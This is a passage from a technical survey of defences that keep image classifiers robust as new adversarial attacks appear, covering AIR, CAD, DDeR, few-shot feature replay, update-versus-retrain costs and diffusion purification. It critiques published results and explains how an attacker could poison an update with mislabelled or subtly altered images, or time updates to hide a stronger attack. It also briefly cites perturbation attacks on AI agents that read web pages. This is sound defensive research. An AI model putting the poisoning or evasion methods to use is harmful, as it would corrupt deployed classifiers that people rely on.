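The l2 and l-infinity results are harder to interpret. The network that started with l2 kept more l2 robustness, the one that started with l-infinity kept more l-infinity robustness, and neither matched the single-attack networks on both. The two kinds of robustness may conflict, but the updates may also have been too short, the network too small or the training data too limited. The from-scratch network doesn't show which explanation is right, because the l-infinity-first updates did better than it on all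 four attacks. In their conference talk, Dai and colleagues listed the theoretical limits of training on several attacks as future work.

A defender can investigate a loss of robustness without knowing those limits. If l2 accuracy has dropped, the defender can fine-tune a copy of the updated model for a few more epochs with a larger share of l2 batches. If l2 accuracy recovers while the other accuracies hold, forgetting caused the drop, and the copy is the better model to deploy. If l2 accuracy recovers only when accuracy against another attack falls, the cause remains uncertain, and the defender has to decide which attack is the greater threat or try a larger network and more data.

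## Updating from a few captured attack images

Ordinary fine-tuning runs the new attack's code on the training images, and replay reruns the code of every earlier attack. Neither is possible for a defender who has caught some altered images but doesn't know how the attacker made them. This problem is called adversarial resilience. Another defender may have the new attack's code but nothing from earlier attacks, perhaps because privacy rules required deleting the old images. Researchers have published several methods for one or both of these cases. Some designs are clever, but most reported accuracies come from tests with weaker attacks than a determined attacker could mount.

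### AIR: replay through the old model

AIR (Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay), which Zhou and Hua introduced in *Defense without Forgetting*, keeps no data from earlier attacks and relies on the old model's answers instead. All attacked versions of a photograph lie close to the same original. If the new model agrees with the old one on images near the new adversarial examples, it may therefore also keep the old behaviour on earlier attacks. An update works like this:

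1. Freeze a copy of the old model.
2. Run the new attack on a batch of training images and apply the usual adversarial training loss.
3. Add random noise to the attacked images, then rotate, crop, flip or partly erase them. This breaks up the attack's pattern but leaves the subject recognisable. Penalise the new model for answering differently from the old one on these copies.
4. Blend pairs of attacked images, using between 30% and 70% of each, and penalise disagreement with the old model on the blends.
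5. Penalise the new model for giving different answers to an attacked image and its noisy copy.

In step 4, the old model classifies the blend itself. Zhou and Hua also tried averaging its predictions for the two separate images, but errors in those predictions accumulated and training sometimes collapsed.

Step 2 requires the new attack's code, so AIR can't help a defender who has only captured images. Defenders who can't store users' images because of privacy rules may also have little need for AIR. They can still keep the old attack procedures, which contain no personal data, and anyone who can run the new attack on the training images can run the old attacks too. AIR is most useful when the old procedures are lost, such as when a company takes over a model that someone else trained.

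Zhou and Hua also note that AIR's results can fluctuate, and suggest monitoring training to select a better model. But a defender without the old attacks can't measure robustness to them, so can't use it to select a model.

### Forgetting PGD or overfitting to FGSM

The most dramatic forgetting in *Defense without Forgetting* occurred when a network trained on PGD and then on FGSM. Both procedures search the same l-infinity ball, and FGSM is the weaker search, so a network that resists PGD should already resist FGSM. These are the accuracies after the second stage, in percent, with PGD first in each pair:

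| Images | Plain adversarial training | AIR | Trained on both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.56 and 96.96 | 96.25 and 97.93 | 94.29 and 96.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.14 and 60.24 | 43.00 and 52.26 | 42.56 and 49.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.89 and 30.47 | 23.40 and 27.51 | 21.45 and 35.27 |

Zhou and Hua attribute the low PGD accuracy to catastrophic forgetting, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it looks more like catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of training on single-step attacks. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount. A network can become accurate at exactly that distance, and its gradients can send the single step in a harmless direction, while it still misclassifies images closer to the original. FGSM misses these errors, but PGD finds them because it can stop anywhere within the permitted distance.

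The CIFAR-10 accuracies fit this explanation well. After plain training, FGSM accuracy was more than ten points higher than in the network trained on both attacks, and forgetting PGD would not explain that gain. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was 43 points, compared with seven in the jointly trained network. On CIFAR-100, the gap was smaller than in the jointly trained network, so there is no sign of overfitting. AIR improved PGD accuracy there by only 2.5 points.

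Final accuracies can't show whether catastrophic overfitting is the cause. Measuring PGD accuracy every few batches would help, because catastrophic overfitting usually appears as a sudden drop. The cause affects the remedy, since a defender can often prevent overfitting without replay by using several search steps in training. In this case, a defender who already trains on PGD has no reason to train on FGSM.

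Another of Zhou and Hua's experiments is better evidence for AIR. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks with a large perturbation limit and then a small one, so the first stage included larger image changes than the second. Accuracy under the stronger attack was 10.89% after plain training, 29.09% with AIR and 36.57% with joint training. AIR therefore recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

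### CAD: new outputs for each attack

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (CAD) is a method for captured images. It keeps the original classifier in service and adds a second network, the defence model, to handle attacked images. A small third network decides how much weight each of the two gets. The preparation before deployment has four steps:

1. Train the defence model on PGD examples made against the original classifier.
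2. During this training, give the defence model spare outputs for future attacks, and add loss terms that keep the existing classes compact so that the spare outputs have room.
3. Train the small network to tell clean images from altered ones.
4. Freeze every layer of the defence model except the last.

An update begins once enough images of a new attack have accumulated:

1. Collect ten images per class with their correct labels, and discard those that the defence model already classifies correctly.
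2. Add one new output per class. If "cat" is output 3 for PGD images, it becomes output 13 for the next attack and output 23 for the one after that.
3. Train the new outputs for four epochs on the captured images, mixed with stored feature averages from earlier attacks.
4. Average the features of the new images in each class and store the results for later updates.

CAD classifies an image by combining the scores of the original classifier and the defence model. Outputs 3, 13 and 23 all count as "cat", so CAD doesn't have to identify the attack correctly.

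The stored averages take little space. A WideResNet-28-10, the network used for CIFAR-10, produces 640 features per image, so each attack adds 6,400 numbers, whereas 100 captured images contain 307,200 pixel values. The averages also stay valid, because the frozen layers always give the same features for the same image. But frozen layers can't learn new features, so retraining the last layer may not be enough if an attack bends the image in a way that the frozen layers handle badly.

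The main test on CIFAR-10 began with PGD and then added eight other attacks, covering l-infinity, l2, l1 and l0 limits (an l0 limit caps the number of altered pixels). Average accuracy over the attacks encountered so far fell from 94.5% after PGD to 78.2% after all eight additions. The best competing few-shot method ended at 75.3%.

In a shorter test with three added attacks, average accuracy was 85.3% for the full method, 78.5% without the stored averages and 71.8% without the reserved space. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.8% to 55.9% without the original classifier, so the defence model classifies ordinary images poorly by itself.

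Much of CAD's accuracy under unfamiliar attack procedures comes from its initial training rather than from the captured images. After training on PGD alone, CAD was 70.8–72.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 under four l-infinity procedures it had not been trained on. Adapting it to four other procedures raised its accuracy to only 76.4–77.5%.

### SSEAT and DDeR: stored images and expert modules

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) describes an earlier method, SSEAT (Sustainable Self-Evolving Adversarial Training, 2024). SSEAT stores attacked images in a buffer and mixes them into the training for each new attack. To protect accuracy on clean images, it also trains the new model to reproduce an older model's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation.

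Buffers are simple, but the stored images become outdated as the model's weights change. A small buffer can also produce misleading gradients, as *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* reports. Its experiments include a buffer of only 200 images.

DDeR, the method that Wang, Wang and Qian propose, adds small modules to a network whose own weights never change. The network is CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. DDeR works as follows:

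1. Attach a shared set of "experts", each a small trainable correction to the frozen weights.
2. For each new attack, add a router, which is a single layer that scores the experts for a given image. Keep only the highest scores and convert them into weights. If three experts score 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 and DDeR keeps two, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.
3. When another attack arrives, average the stored weights of the most active experts with their current weights, so that the experts keep some of what they learned earlier.
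4. Train a "sentinel" network to choose a router for each image, since nobody tells the model which attack it is facing.
5. To train the sentinel without old images, store the mean and covariance of each attack's features, then draw artificial features from a normal distribution with those values.

DDeR has only about 58,000 trainable parameters, compared with at least 82 million for the competing methods. Much of its accuracy depends on the sentinel. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet-1K, adding the sentinel to the experts and routers raised PGD accuracy from 55.93% to 64.63% and clean accuracy from 54.46% to 66.46%. An attacker who knows about the sentinel could try to make it pick the wrong router. DDeR also trains on adversarial examples generated from the whole training set, so it does not address the shortage of new attack images.

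### Few-shot training with synthetic features

In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang and colleagues combine feature replay with small samples of each attack, usually ten images per class. Their method has three parts:

1. A margin loss pushes clean images away from the decision boundaries, the places where the predicted label changes. A small alteration is then less likely to carry an image across.
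2. For each past attack, the trainer fits a Gaussian mixture to the features of the attacked images. Later updates include artificial features drawn from this mixture.
3. A balancing loss steers each update towards weights that suit all the attacks, so that no single attack dominates.

A Gaussian mixture combines several normal distributions. Suppose half of the attacked cat images have a feature value near −2 and the other half near 2. A single normal distribution centred on 0 would produce many values near 0, where there are no actual attacked cat images. Sampling from a mixture involves picking one of the two groups and then drawing a value near its centre.

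According to the supplementary materials for *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (2026), artificial features match those of real attacked images more closely when they are generated from a mixture of normal distributions than from a single one. The distance between artificial and real features was 0.87 to 1.05 with a mixture and 1.42 to 1.74 with a single distribution. Ten images per class are still very few for fitting a mixture, since four groups would leave only two or three images for each.

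On ImageNet-1K, the method reached 33.53% accuracy under PGD, 28.91% under AutoAttack and 64.51% on clean images. With the same margin-based initial training, SSEAT reached 31.62%, 27.24% and 53.12%. The method's advantage is about two points on attacked images and about 11 points on clean images.

A harder test used at most 100 images per attack instead of 10,000, with zero to ten images from each of ten randomly chosen classes. AutoAttack accuracy was 22.36%, only 6.6 points lower than with the full sample. As with CAD, much of the robustness seems to come from the initial training.

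The order of the attacks made little difference. When Carlini–Wagner (CW), an optimisation-based attack, came first and PGD last, accuracy was 30.54% under AutoAttack and 62.18% on clean images. This is reassuring, although it compares only two orderings of the same five attacks.

The methods differ in what they need and what they keep:

| Method | Needed from the new attack | Kept from earlier attacks |
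|---|---|---|
| AIR | Code to run it | The old model |
| SSEAT | Attacked training images | A buffer of attacked images |
| DDeR | Attacked training images | Feature statistics, routers and some expert weights |
| CAD | Ten labelled images per class | One feature average per class and attack |
| Few-shot method (2026) | Up to ten labelled images per class | A Gaussian mixture of features |

### The limits of grey-box tests

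CAD's high accuracies come from grey-box tests, in which the attacker knows the original classifier but not the defence around it. *Continual Adversarial Defense* computes all attacked images for these tests, in training and in evaluation, against the undefended classifier, so none of the attacks are adapted to CAD. A white-box attacker, who can see the whole defended system, would be harder to resist. CAD's accuracy on clean images doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. It is about 96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86% for Dai and colleagues' l-infinity-trained network.

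The grey-box problem can be easy when there are no limits on images or memory. A version of CAD without these limits trains a separate defence model for each attack, and its average accuracy after nine attacks was 95.2%, almost as high as clean accuracy. A network trained on many images from one fixed attack procedure can learn to recognise them and undo the effect, without having to resist every change the attacker could make.

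An attacker who can see CAD can attack it in several ways. The attacker can alter an image so that the small third network treats it as clean and gives most of the weight to the original classifier, whose accuracy under PGD is 0.6%. The attacker can also target the defence model directly, because it was trained on images made against a different network and never on attacks against its own weights.

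Grey-box results still matter for attackers who behave much like the one in these tests, such as someone who runs published code on a publicly available classifier and posts the images without checking whether they work. But an attacker who can query the deployed system will notice when images stop working, and can then switch to an attack that needs no gradients or train a stand-in model. A defender who used grey-box figures to set the error limits of continual adaptive robustness would probably exceed those limits as soon as such an attacker appeared.

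The comparison with other defences is also uneven. CAD had 81.9% to 83.7% accuracy under nine l-infinity procedures on ImageNet-100, while MeanSparse, the best adversarially trained competitor, had 69.3% to 71.8%. MeanSparse has no separate undefended classifier for a grey-box attacker to target, so the researchers tested it with black-box attacks instead. These results are weak evidence of which defence would last longer against an attacker who adapts.

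### DDeR's implausible accuracies

Because AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, accuracy under it should be no higher than under PGD at the same limit. Yet Wang and colleagues report the following for DDeR on ImageNet-1K, with a limit of 8/255 for both PGD and AutoAttack:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD | 67.38% |
| AutoAttack | 68.49% |
| DeepFool | 69.79% |
| Clean images | 70.34% |

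Five of the seven methods in the comparison show the same reversal between PGD and AutoAttack. DDeR's small loss from clean accuracy is just as surprising. It lost less than two points under AutoAttack, whereas the l-infinity-trained vision transformer in ImageNet-UA lost almost 20 points at half this limit.

The most likely reason AutoAttack does less damage than PGD in the table is that the test images were stale. Wang and colleagues describe generating training and test data with each attack, but don't mention rerunning the attacks against the final weights. If they generated the test images once, against another model or an earlier stage, the table measures how well those images transfer to DDeR. AutoAttack is a stronger search than PGD, but its images could easily transfer worse.

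Of the five attacks in the sequence, DeepFool did the least damage to DDeR, which fits this explanation. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the model it attacks, so its images lie just past that model's decision boundary. Another model with a slightly different boundary would often classify them correctly.

Blocked gradients are another possible explanation. Choosing a few experts and discarding the rest is an abrupt step, which may make a gradient-based attack search poorly. A defender could distinguish the two explanations by rerunning every attack on the final model, including Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Until someone does this, DDeR's accuracies are not reliable measures of robustness.

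The union accuracy results have a different problem. Wang and colleagues tested seven methods on l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, and union accuracy equals l1 accuracy to two decimal places in every row of their results. DDeR, for example, had accuracies of 58.33% under l-infinity, 42.75% under l2 and 38.21% under l1, and its reported union accuracy was also 38.21%.

Union accuracy can exactly equal l1 accuracy if every image that fails under l2 or l-infinity also fails under l1. This can happen when one attack is much stronger than the others, but it is unlikely for seven models whose l1 and l2 accuracies are only a few points apart. The union column more likely shows the lowest of the three accuracies. If so, 38.21% is an upper limit on DDeR's true union accuracy, which could be far lower.

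The attack limits also raise doubts. They are 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, the usual settings for small CIFAR-10 images. An l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph alters each value by about a third of one brightness level. Yet all seven models did worse under this attack than under l-infinity changes of up to eight levels. An attacker can concentrate an l2 change on fewer pixels, but that hardly seems enough to explain the result.

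Some of the few-shot results have similar problems. One table in the supplementary materials, which tests PGD at two perturbation limits with 20 and 50 steps, can't be used as evidence for the few-shot method. Six of its seven rows contain the same numbers as a table in the DDeR paper, with the four attack columns in reverse order. These include the row for the new method, which matches DDeR's. In the reversed order, 50 steps at 16/255 leave 55.78% accuracy and 20 steps at 8/255 leave 24.12%, so the stronger attack appears to do less harm.

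The few-shot method's 70.77% CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, with ten captured images per class, is also hard to believe if the perturbation limit was the usual 8/255. Croce and Hein's very large WideResNet-70-16 reached only 65.6% under l-infinity attack, even with full adversarial training. Testing on attack images made before the model was updated would explain the difference. The ImageNet-1K results are more plausible, since both attacks reduced accuracy substantially and AutoAttack reduced it more than PGD.

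### New procedures in a familiar attack space

Many of the "new attacks" in these experiments are new procedures for searching the same l-infinity space. These include all nine attacks in CAD's ImageNet-100 test, and FGSM and PGD in the tests of AIR. Of the seven attacks in DDeR's longer sequence, only one has a different kind of limit, on the number of pixels it can change. Sharing a search space makes transfer between attacks easier and may explain why CAD does so well with ten images per class.

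CAD's longer CIFAR-10 sequence is more varied, with l0, l1 and l2 attacks, and average accuracy fell by 16 points during it. But every attack in it changes pixel values in place. None of the update sequences includes StAdv or ReColor, so the experiments don't show whether a few images are enough to learn an attack that warps or recolours an image.

The closest evidence comes from DDeR's tests on attacks it had not trained on. Wang and colleagues report 60.45% accuracy under an elastic attack, 48.31% under snow and 47.49% under fog. The doubts about stale test images also apply to these results.

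A defender can sometimes use captured images to identify an unknown attack as a familiar type. If the attacker started from a public photograph, the defender can subtract the original and examine the difference. A difference that never exceeds 8/255 suggests an l-infinity attack, and displaced edges suggest a spatial one. The defender can then run a known procedure for that type of attack against the current weights, generating new examples for training and testing the update. The procedure may search a slightly different space from the attacker's.

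### How an attacker could poison the update

CAD's captured images come from web crawlers, security staff and users of the classifier. Anyone who can post or submit images can therefore influence the next update. The experiments on CAD, AIR, DDeR and the 2026 few-shot method assume that every captured image is labeled correctly.

The simplest way to poison an update is to submit ordinary images with wrong labels. CAD's filter would make this more effective. It discards captured images that the model already classifies correctly, but it would keep an unaltered image of a dog labelled "cat" as a successful attack, because the model's prediction differs from the label. Suppose a defender receives 90 genuine attack images and ten mislabelled dog images. If the model already classifies 65 of the attack images correctly, 25 remain, and the mislabelled images' share of the training data rises from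 10% to 29%.

The damage would persist in the stored averages. If three of the ten "cat" images show dogs, the "cat" average moves 30% of the way towards the average of those dogs, and every later update replays that average as a correct example. CAD's frozen layers limit the harm somewhat, since the poisoned images can't corrupt the features.

An attacker can also influence when updates happen. CAD starts an update once enough images have accumulated, so an attacker could trigger one at a convenient moment by flooding it with images from a trivial attack. A more serious attack could then go unnoticed while the defender is busy.

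Kluss and Bunzel measured how much wrong labels can harm a network that learns new classes in stages. They gave all the images in one update the label of a class that would arrive later, for example by labelling every handwritten 2 as a 9. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62% on MNIST and up to 40% on CIFAR-10. The attacker had to control all the data in the poisoned update, which is a strong assumption for a system with many contributors. Kluss and Bunzel leave attacks on small subsets to future work.

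Their subtler attacks kept the correct labels and made small, hard-to-see changes to, on average, fewer than half of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 update. When the altered images belonged to the class the network was currently learning, accuracy on clean test images of that class fell almost to zero for most updates. Effects on the next update were much weaker and less consistent, with accuracy falling by up to 10% in some cases and rising in others.

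Checking labels would stop the simplest attacks. Two people can label each image independently, without seeing the submitted label, and the defender can discard any image on which they disagree. The small samples used in the few-shot setting are quicker to check. At five seconds per image, the two people need about 17 minutes of combined work for 100 CIFAR-10 images, but 28 hours for 10,000 ImageNet images.

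Label checks can't detect altered images with correct labels, so the defender also needs to limit the influence of each source. For example, the defender could accept at most one image per class from any user and prefer images that the security team found itself. An attacker with many accounts could evade a limit based only on accounts. Using the median of each feature instead of the mean would reduce the effect of any false images that get through. With three false images out of ten, each median stays within the range of the genuine values.

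Before release, the defender can train the update several times, leaving out one source each time, and compare the resulting models on clean images and known attacks. If leaving out a source improves the model considerably, people should inspect that source's images. The defender should also record which images went into each stored average. Otherwise, removing a bad source later may require rebuilding every average when the necessary data no longer exists.

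A poisoned update that harms only the next update could pass all of these comparisons. To check for this, the defender can rehearse the next update by fine-tuning copies of the old and new models on an attack that neither has trained on. If the new model learns the attack much more slowly than the old one or reaches much lower accuracy, the defender should hold back the release and examine the latest submissions. The rehearsal takes time during the grace period, and it can miss poison aimed at an attack very different from the one the defender chose.

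## Choosing between repeated updates, retraining and defences that need no update

A defender who expects further attacks can keep updating one model, retrain from scratch after each discovery, or add a defence meant to resist new attacks without further training. The first two differ mainly in training time, and the published figures need careful reading.

### What three updates cost

Dai and colleagues compared updating with retraining on CIFAR-10, using l2, StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor attacks. Training one network from scratch on all four with the worst-attack rule took 61.09 hours and gave a union accuracy of 37.44%. Initial training with ALR and three updates with proportional sampling took 26.86 hours in total and gave 34.92%.

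The time saved comes from fine-tuning, not ALR. Without ALR, worst-attack updates take a total of 26.75 hours across all steps and give a union accuracy of 36.02%.

The 61.09 hours also cover only one training run, which could not start until the defender knew all four attacks. A defender who retrained after every discovery would need earlier runs on two and three attacks as well. The table adds these up:

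| Strategy | Hours before deployment | Hours after deployment | Final union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional updates | 8.68 | 7.01 | 29.44% |
| Proportional updates with ALR | 17.17 | 9.69 | 34.92% |
| Worst-attack updates | 8.68 | 18.07 | 36.02% |
| Retraining each time, random attack per batch | 8.68 | 34.99 | 30.76% |
| Retraining each time, worst attack per image | 8.68 | 163.82 | 37.44% |

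Dai and colleagues counted training hours only up to the best epoch for networks trained from scratch, but counted all ten epochs for fine-tuning. This favours retraining, because a defender can't tell which epoch is best until later ones have finished. At the speed of the last worst-attack update, 100 epochs would take about 85 hours instead of 61.

The hours are also imprecise. The appendix lists 55.54 hours for the same four-attack run. It also lists a shorter time for initial training with ALR, which would reduce the total for regularized updates to 20.84 hours. Worst-attack training on three attacks supposedly took 79.04 hours, longer than on four, although three attacks need fewer searches. A difference of a few hours means little, but the gap between 18 and 164 hours is far too large to be an error of this kind.

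ALR helps most before the first update, when it raised union accuracy over all four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%. Later, it makes proportional sampling more attractive. Proportional updates take about half as long as worst-attack updates, and ALR reduces their final shortfall in union accuracy from 6.6 points to 1.1.

### Exposure while the update is running

Multiplying the deployed model's error rate under the new attack by the hours until an update is ready gives a rough measure of exposure. If an attacker submits one StAdv image an hour, this is the expected number of images the model misclassifies before the update.

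| First model and response to StAdv | Error before the update | Training hours | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, then retraining with the worst-attack rule | 97.92% | 23.69 | 23.2 |
| Plain training, then a worst-attack update | 97.92% | 4.00 | 3.9 |
| Plain training, then a proportional update | 97.92% | 2.40 | 2.4 |
| ALR, then a proportional update with ALR | 51.77% | 3.47 | 1.8 |

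Most of the fall from 3.9 to 1.8 comes from the faster sampling rule. With the same calculation for the l-infinity and ReColor updates, total exposure is 11.7 for plain training with worst-attack updates and 5.2 for ALR with proportional updates.

These estimates leave out the time needed to discover the attack, implement it and test the updated model, which could easily take longer than a few hours of training. If those steps took 48 hours, exposure to StAdv would be about 51 with the worst-attack update, 49 with the plain proportional update and 27 with ALR. Saving an hour or two of training would then reduce exposure only slightly, while starting with a more robust model would nearly halve it.

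The measure is suited to cases where attackers want many images to get through, but an attacker trying to fool face authentication may need only one success. If every attempt had an independent 52% chance of fooling the ALR model, an attacker would have an 89% chance of at least one success in three attempts. A face authentication system therefore needs a limit on repeated attempts, or a second identity check until the update is ready.

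### When retraining is worth the wait

Retraining from scratch did better on the other two datasets. The table gives final union accuracy on the same four attacks, with total training hours in brackets. The updated models started with the l2 attack, and the hours for retraining cover only the final run.

| Training | ImageNette | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional updates with ALR | 42.62% (3.6) | 8.11% (31.6) |
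| Worst-attack updates | 41.40% (4.3) | 14.55% (32.7) |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 45.71% (4.6 or 9.6) | 14.57% (22.9) |
| From scratch, worst attack per image | 55.31% (14.6) | 18.74% (101.4) |

The appendix lists two different times for the random-attack run on ImageNette, but even the longer one fits within a grace period of a day or more. The resulting model was more robust than either updated one. Even with longer updates of 25 epochs each, the worst-attack updates on ImageNette reached only 44.76%, more than ten points below the best retrained network.

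Most of this gap disappeared when the sequence began with l-infinity attacks, where worst-attack updates came within about one point of retraining on both collections. A defender who started with a less suitable attack therefore has more to gain from retraining.

Dai and colleagues say that neither theory nor experiments have settled whether updating or retraining is better. They suggest that a measure of how similar a new attack is to the known ones could help a defender decide, since an update may not be enough if the new attack is very different.

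Some new attacks don't require an update, because training on them uses computing time and barely improves accuracy. After the l-infinity update, the ALR network already had 72.16% accuracy under ReColor, and training on ReColor raised this only to 72.35%. Union accuracy over all four attacks fell slightly, from 35.52% to 34.92%. In the sequence that began with l-infinity, the final update on l2 raised l2 accuracy from 60.42% to 60.69% but reduced union accuracy from 40.69% to 38.24%.

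These results suggest the following choices:

- Keep the deployed model if it meets the strict limit with the new attack included.
- Update it if a full retraining run would outlast the grace period. Use the worst-attack rule if there is time, and proportional sampling with ALR if there isn't.
- Retrain if a full run fits within the grace period, or if longer updates still leave the model over the limit.
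- If there is enough hardware, start an update and a retraining run together. Release the update first, and replace it if the retrained model does better on the known and held-out attacks.

The last option uses the most computation, but it leaves the classifier vulnerable to the new attack only until the short update is ready. It also protects against a gradual decline over many updates. Researchers have barely studied this decline. Dai and colleagues tested three updates in a row, and *Continual Adversarial Defense* applied eight, but only in grey-box tests.

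As the list of attacks grows, updates will also either take longer or train less on each attack. Worst-attack updates took about two hours per known attack, so an update covering 20 attacks would take about 40 hours. Proportional sampling would still take about three hours, but with fewer batches per attack. If the model's error is the same under every attack, the 3,910 batches in ten epochs on CIFAR-10 would be split into about 980 for each of four attacks, or 195 for each of 20. These experiments do not show whether 195 batches are enough to preserve earlier robustness.

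### Purifying images before classification

Adversarial purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the classifier sees the image. Its best-known version, DiffPure, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. DiffPure works as follows:

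1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random noise $\eta$, giving $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.8. If an attacker changes a pixel value by 8/255 of the brightness range, that change is about 0.056 after step 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.447, about eight times as large. The diffusion model should replace both with plausible image content. Nothing in the procedure depends on a particular attack, so it might resist new attacks without an update.

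*NADD* (2026) points out that purifiers often keep the amount of noise low to preserve ordinary images, which limits their robustness to strong attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification mostly smooths the attacker's changes or redirects their effect, rather than restoring the original image.

### How DiffPure's reported robustness fell

Early tests overestimated DiffPure's robustness because it is hard to attack properly. An attacker must compute gradients through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the added noise changes the result on every run. Attackers typically handle this randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs.

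DiffPure's designers used EOT but only approximated the gradient. They found that DiffPure was more accurate under the gradient-free Square Attack than under AutoAttack, and took this as evidence that its gradients were usable. But the comparison shows only that AutoAttack was the stronger of the two. It doesn't rule out better gradient-based attacks, which researchers soon built.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) computed gradients using a surrogate, a closer approximation of the denoising process. It found that PGD with EOT was generally a stronger attack than AutoAttack, by a margin that grew with the amount of noise added. *DiffAttack* (2023) saved memory by computing the gradient one segment at a time. *ADBM* (2024) argued that the existing tests of DiffPure were still insufficient, partly because the surrogate did not give the full gradient.

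*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports a flaw in how AutoAttack chose between candidate images when used on randomized defences. A randomized classifier can mislabel an image once by chance, so one failure is weak evidence that the image will fool it again. The corrected version tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one the classifier labels correctly least often.

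The most demanding of these tests is by Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, who used exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attack varied widely between the tests:

| Source | Attack | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | AutoAttack, original version | 62.11% |
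| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | AutoAttack, corrected version | 56.25% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | PGD with EOT and surrogate gradients | 50.12% |
| Dou and colleagues | PGD with EOT and exact gradients | 42.20% |

The classifiers and DiffPure settings differ between sources, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole decline. The first two rows come from the same source and differ only in the correction to AutoAttack.

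Other purifiers did worse in the test by Dou and colleagues. One from 2021, which adapts each image using a self-supervised task, had 4.56% accuracy under l-infinity attack, and a diffusion-based one from 2023 had 22.07%. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes this as a recurring pattern, in which defences that have not been tested against strong, tailored attacks often appear more robust than they are.

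A weak test can make a purifier look more robust than it is. One example is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), a shortcut that computes gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this works for JPEG compression and simple filters, which change images little, but poorly for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably. In the tests by Dou and colleagues, DiffPure had 78.53% accuracy under BPDA, far above the 42.20% in the table.

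BPDA can greatly reduce the accuracy of defences that use simpler transformations. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy on altered shopping pages and adding noise gave 39.6%. When the attacker knew the defence, these figures fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than its sampling error.

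### Purification results from 2026

Dou and colleagues propose a purifier that uses a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Adversarial changes distort the relationships between patches and make the reconstruction worse. The defender therefore runs PGD on the incoming image to reduce the reconstruction error, which should undo some of the attacker's changes.

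The best version had 62.13% accuracy under l-infinity attack and 93.11% on clean images, both higher than DiffPure's results in the same comparison. The test used 512 images, so the robust accuracy is uncertain by about four points. This version's purifier was fine-tuned for l-infinity attacks, and the corresponding version without fine-tuning had 50.57% robust accuracy. Much of the improvement therefore came from the kind of attack-specific training that purification was supposed to avoid.

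Dou and colleagues also report that their purifier beats adversarial training, with 75.83% accuracy against 63.35% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. But they measured this with AutoAttack, even though they explain that it tends to overestimate how robust diffusion defences are. Their own stronger attack reduced the purifier's accuracy to 62.13%, so the apparent 12-point lead may not exist. The purifier does have the advantage of needing no extra training images, whereas the competing network used a million.

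Their test on "unseen threats" covers only l1 and l2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best version had 65.11% accuracy under l1 attacks and 73.57% under l2 attacks. Both attacks change pixel values in place, like the l-infinity attack used in fine-tuning, so the results don't show that a defender could skip an update for StAdv or ReColor.

Purifiers can also face new types of attack aimed at them. DiffBreak (Kassis et al., 2025) changes images smoothly over large areas, guided by perceptual measures such as LPIPS. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% on CIFAR-10.

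The earlier example helps explain why smooth changes survive. Averaging the noise over 256 neighbouring pixel values reduces its standard deviation from 0.447 to 0.028. An attacker who shifts all 256 values in the same direction by 0.056 moves their average by twice that remaining noise. The diffusion model may then treat the shift as a real feature of the scene and tend to preserve it.

TARO's own purifier stayed substantially more robust under DiffBreak. It also resisted images made to fool the DiffPure variant, though that is an easier test because the attacker did not target TARO. Replacing DiffPure with TARO in response to DiffBreak would itself be an update to the defence.

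Purification also moves computation from training to everyday use. The best purifier of Dou and colleagues took 29.73 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, or about 0.93 seconds per image. At that rate, purifying 104,000 images would take as long as the initial training and three regularized updates combined (26.86 hours). The two groups may have used different hardware, but a service that checks millions of images a day would still need far more computing time for purification than for occasional updates.

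A purifier is more realistic as a temporary measure during the grace period. It needs no change to the classifier, so a defender could keep one ready, test it on the new attack and switch it on for suspicious images if it helps. The test should use an attacker who knows about the purifier and can compute gradients through it.

### Networks that take the attack strength as an input

One network can also cover a range of attack strengths, as Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, showed with l-infinity attacks. Their threat-conditional network (TCN) takes the expected attack limit $\epsilon$ as a second input. A small added network turns $\epsilon$ into a scale $\Gamma(\epsilon)$ and a shift $B(\epsilon)$ for each channel of the main network's features $F(x)$:

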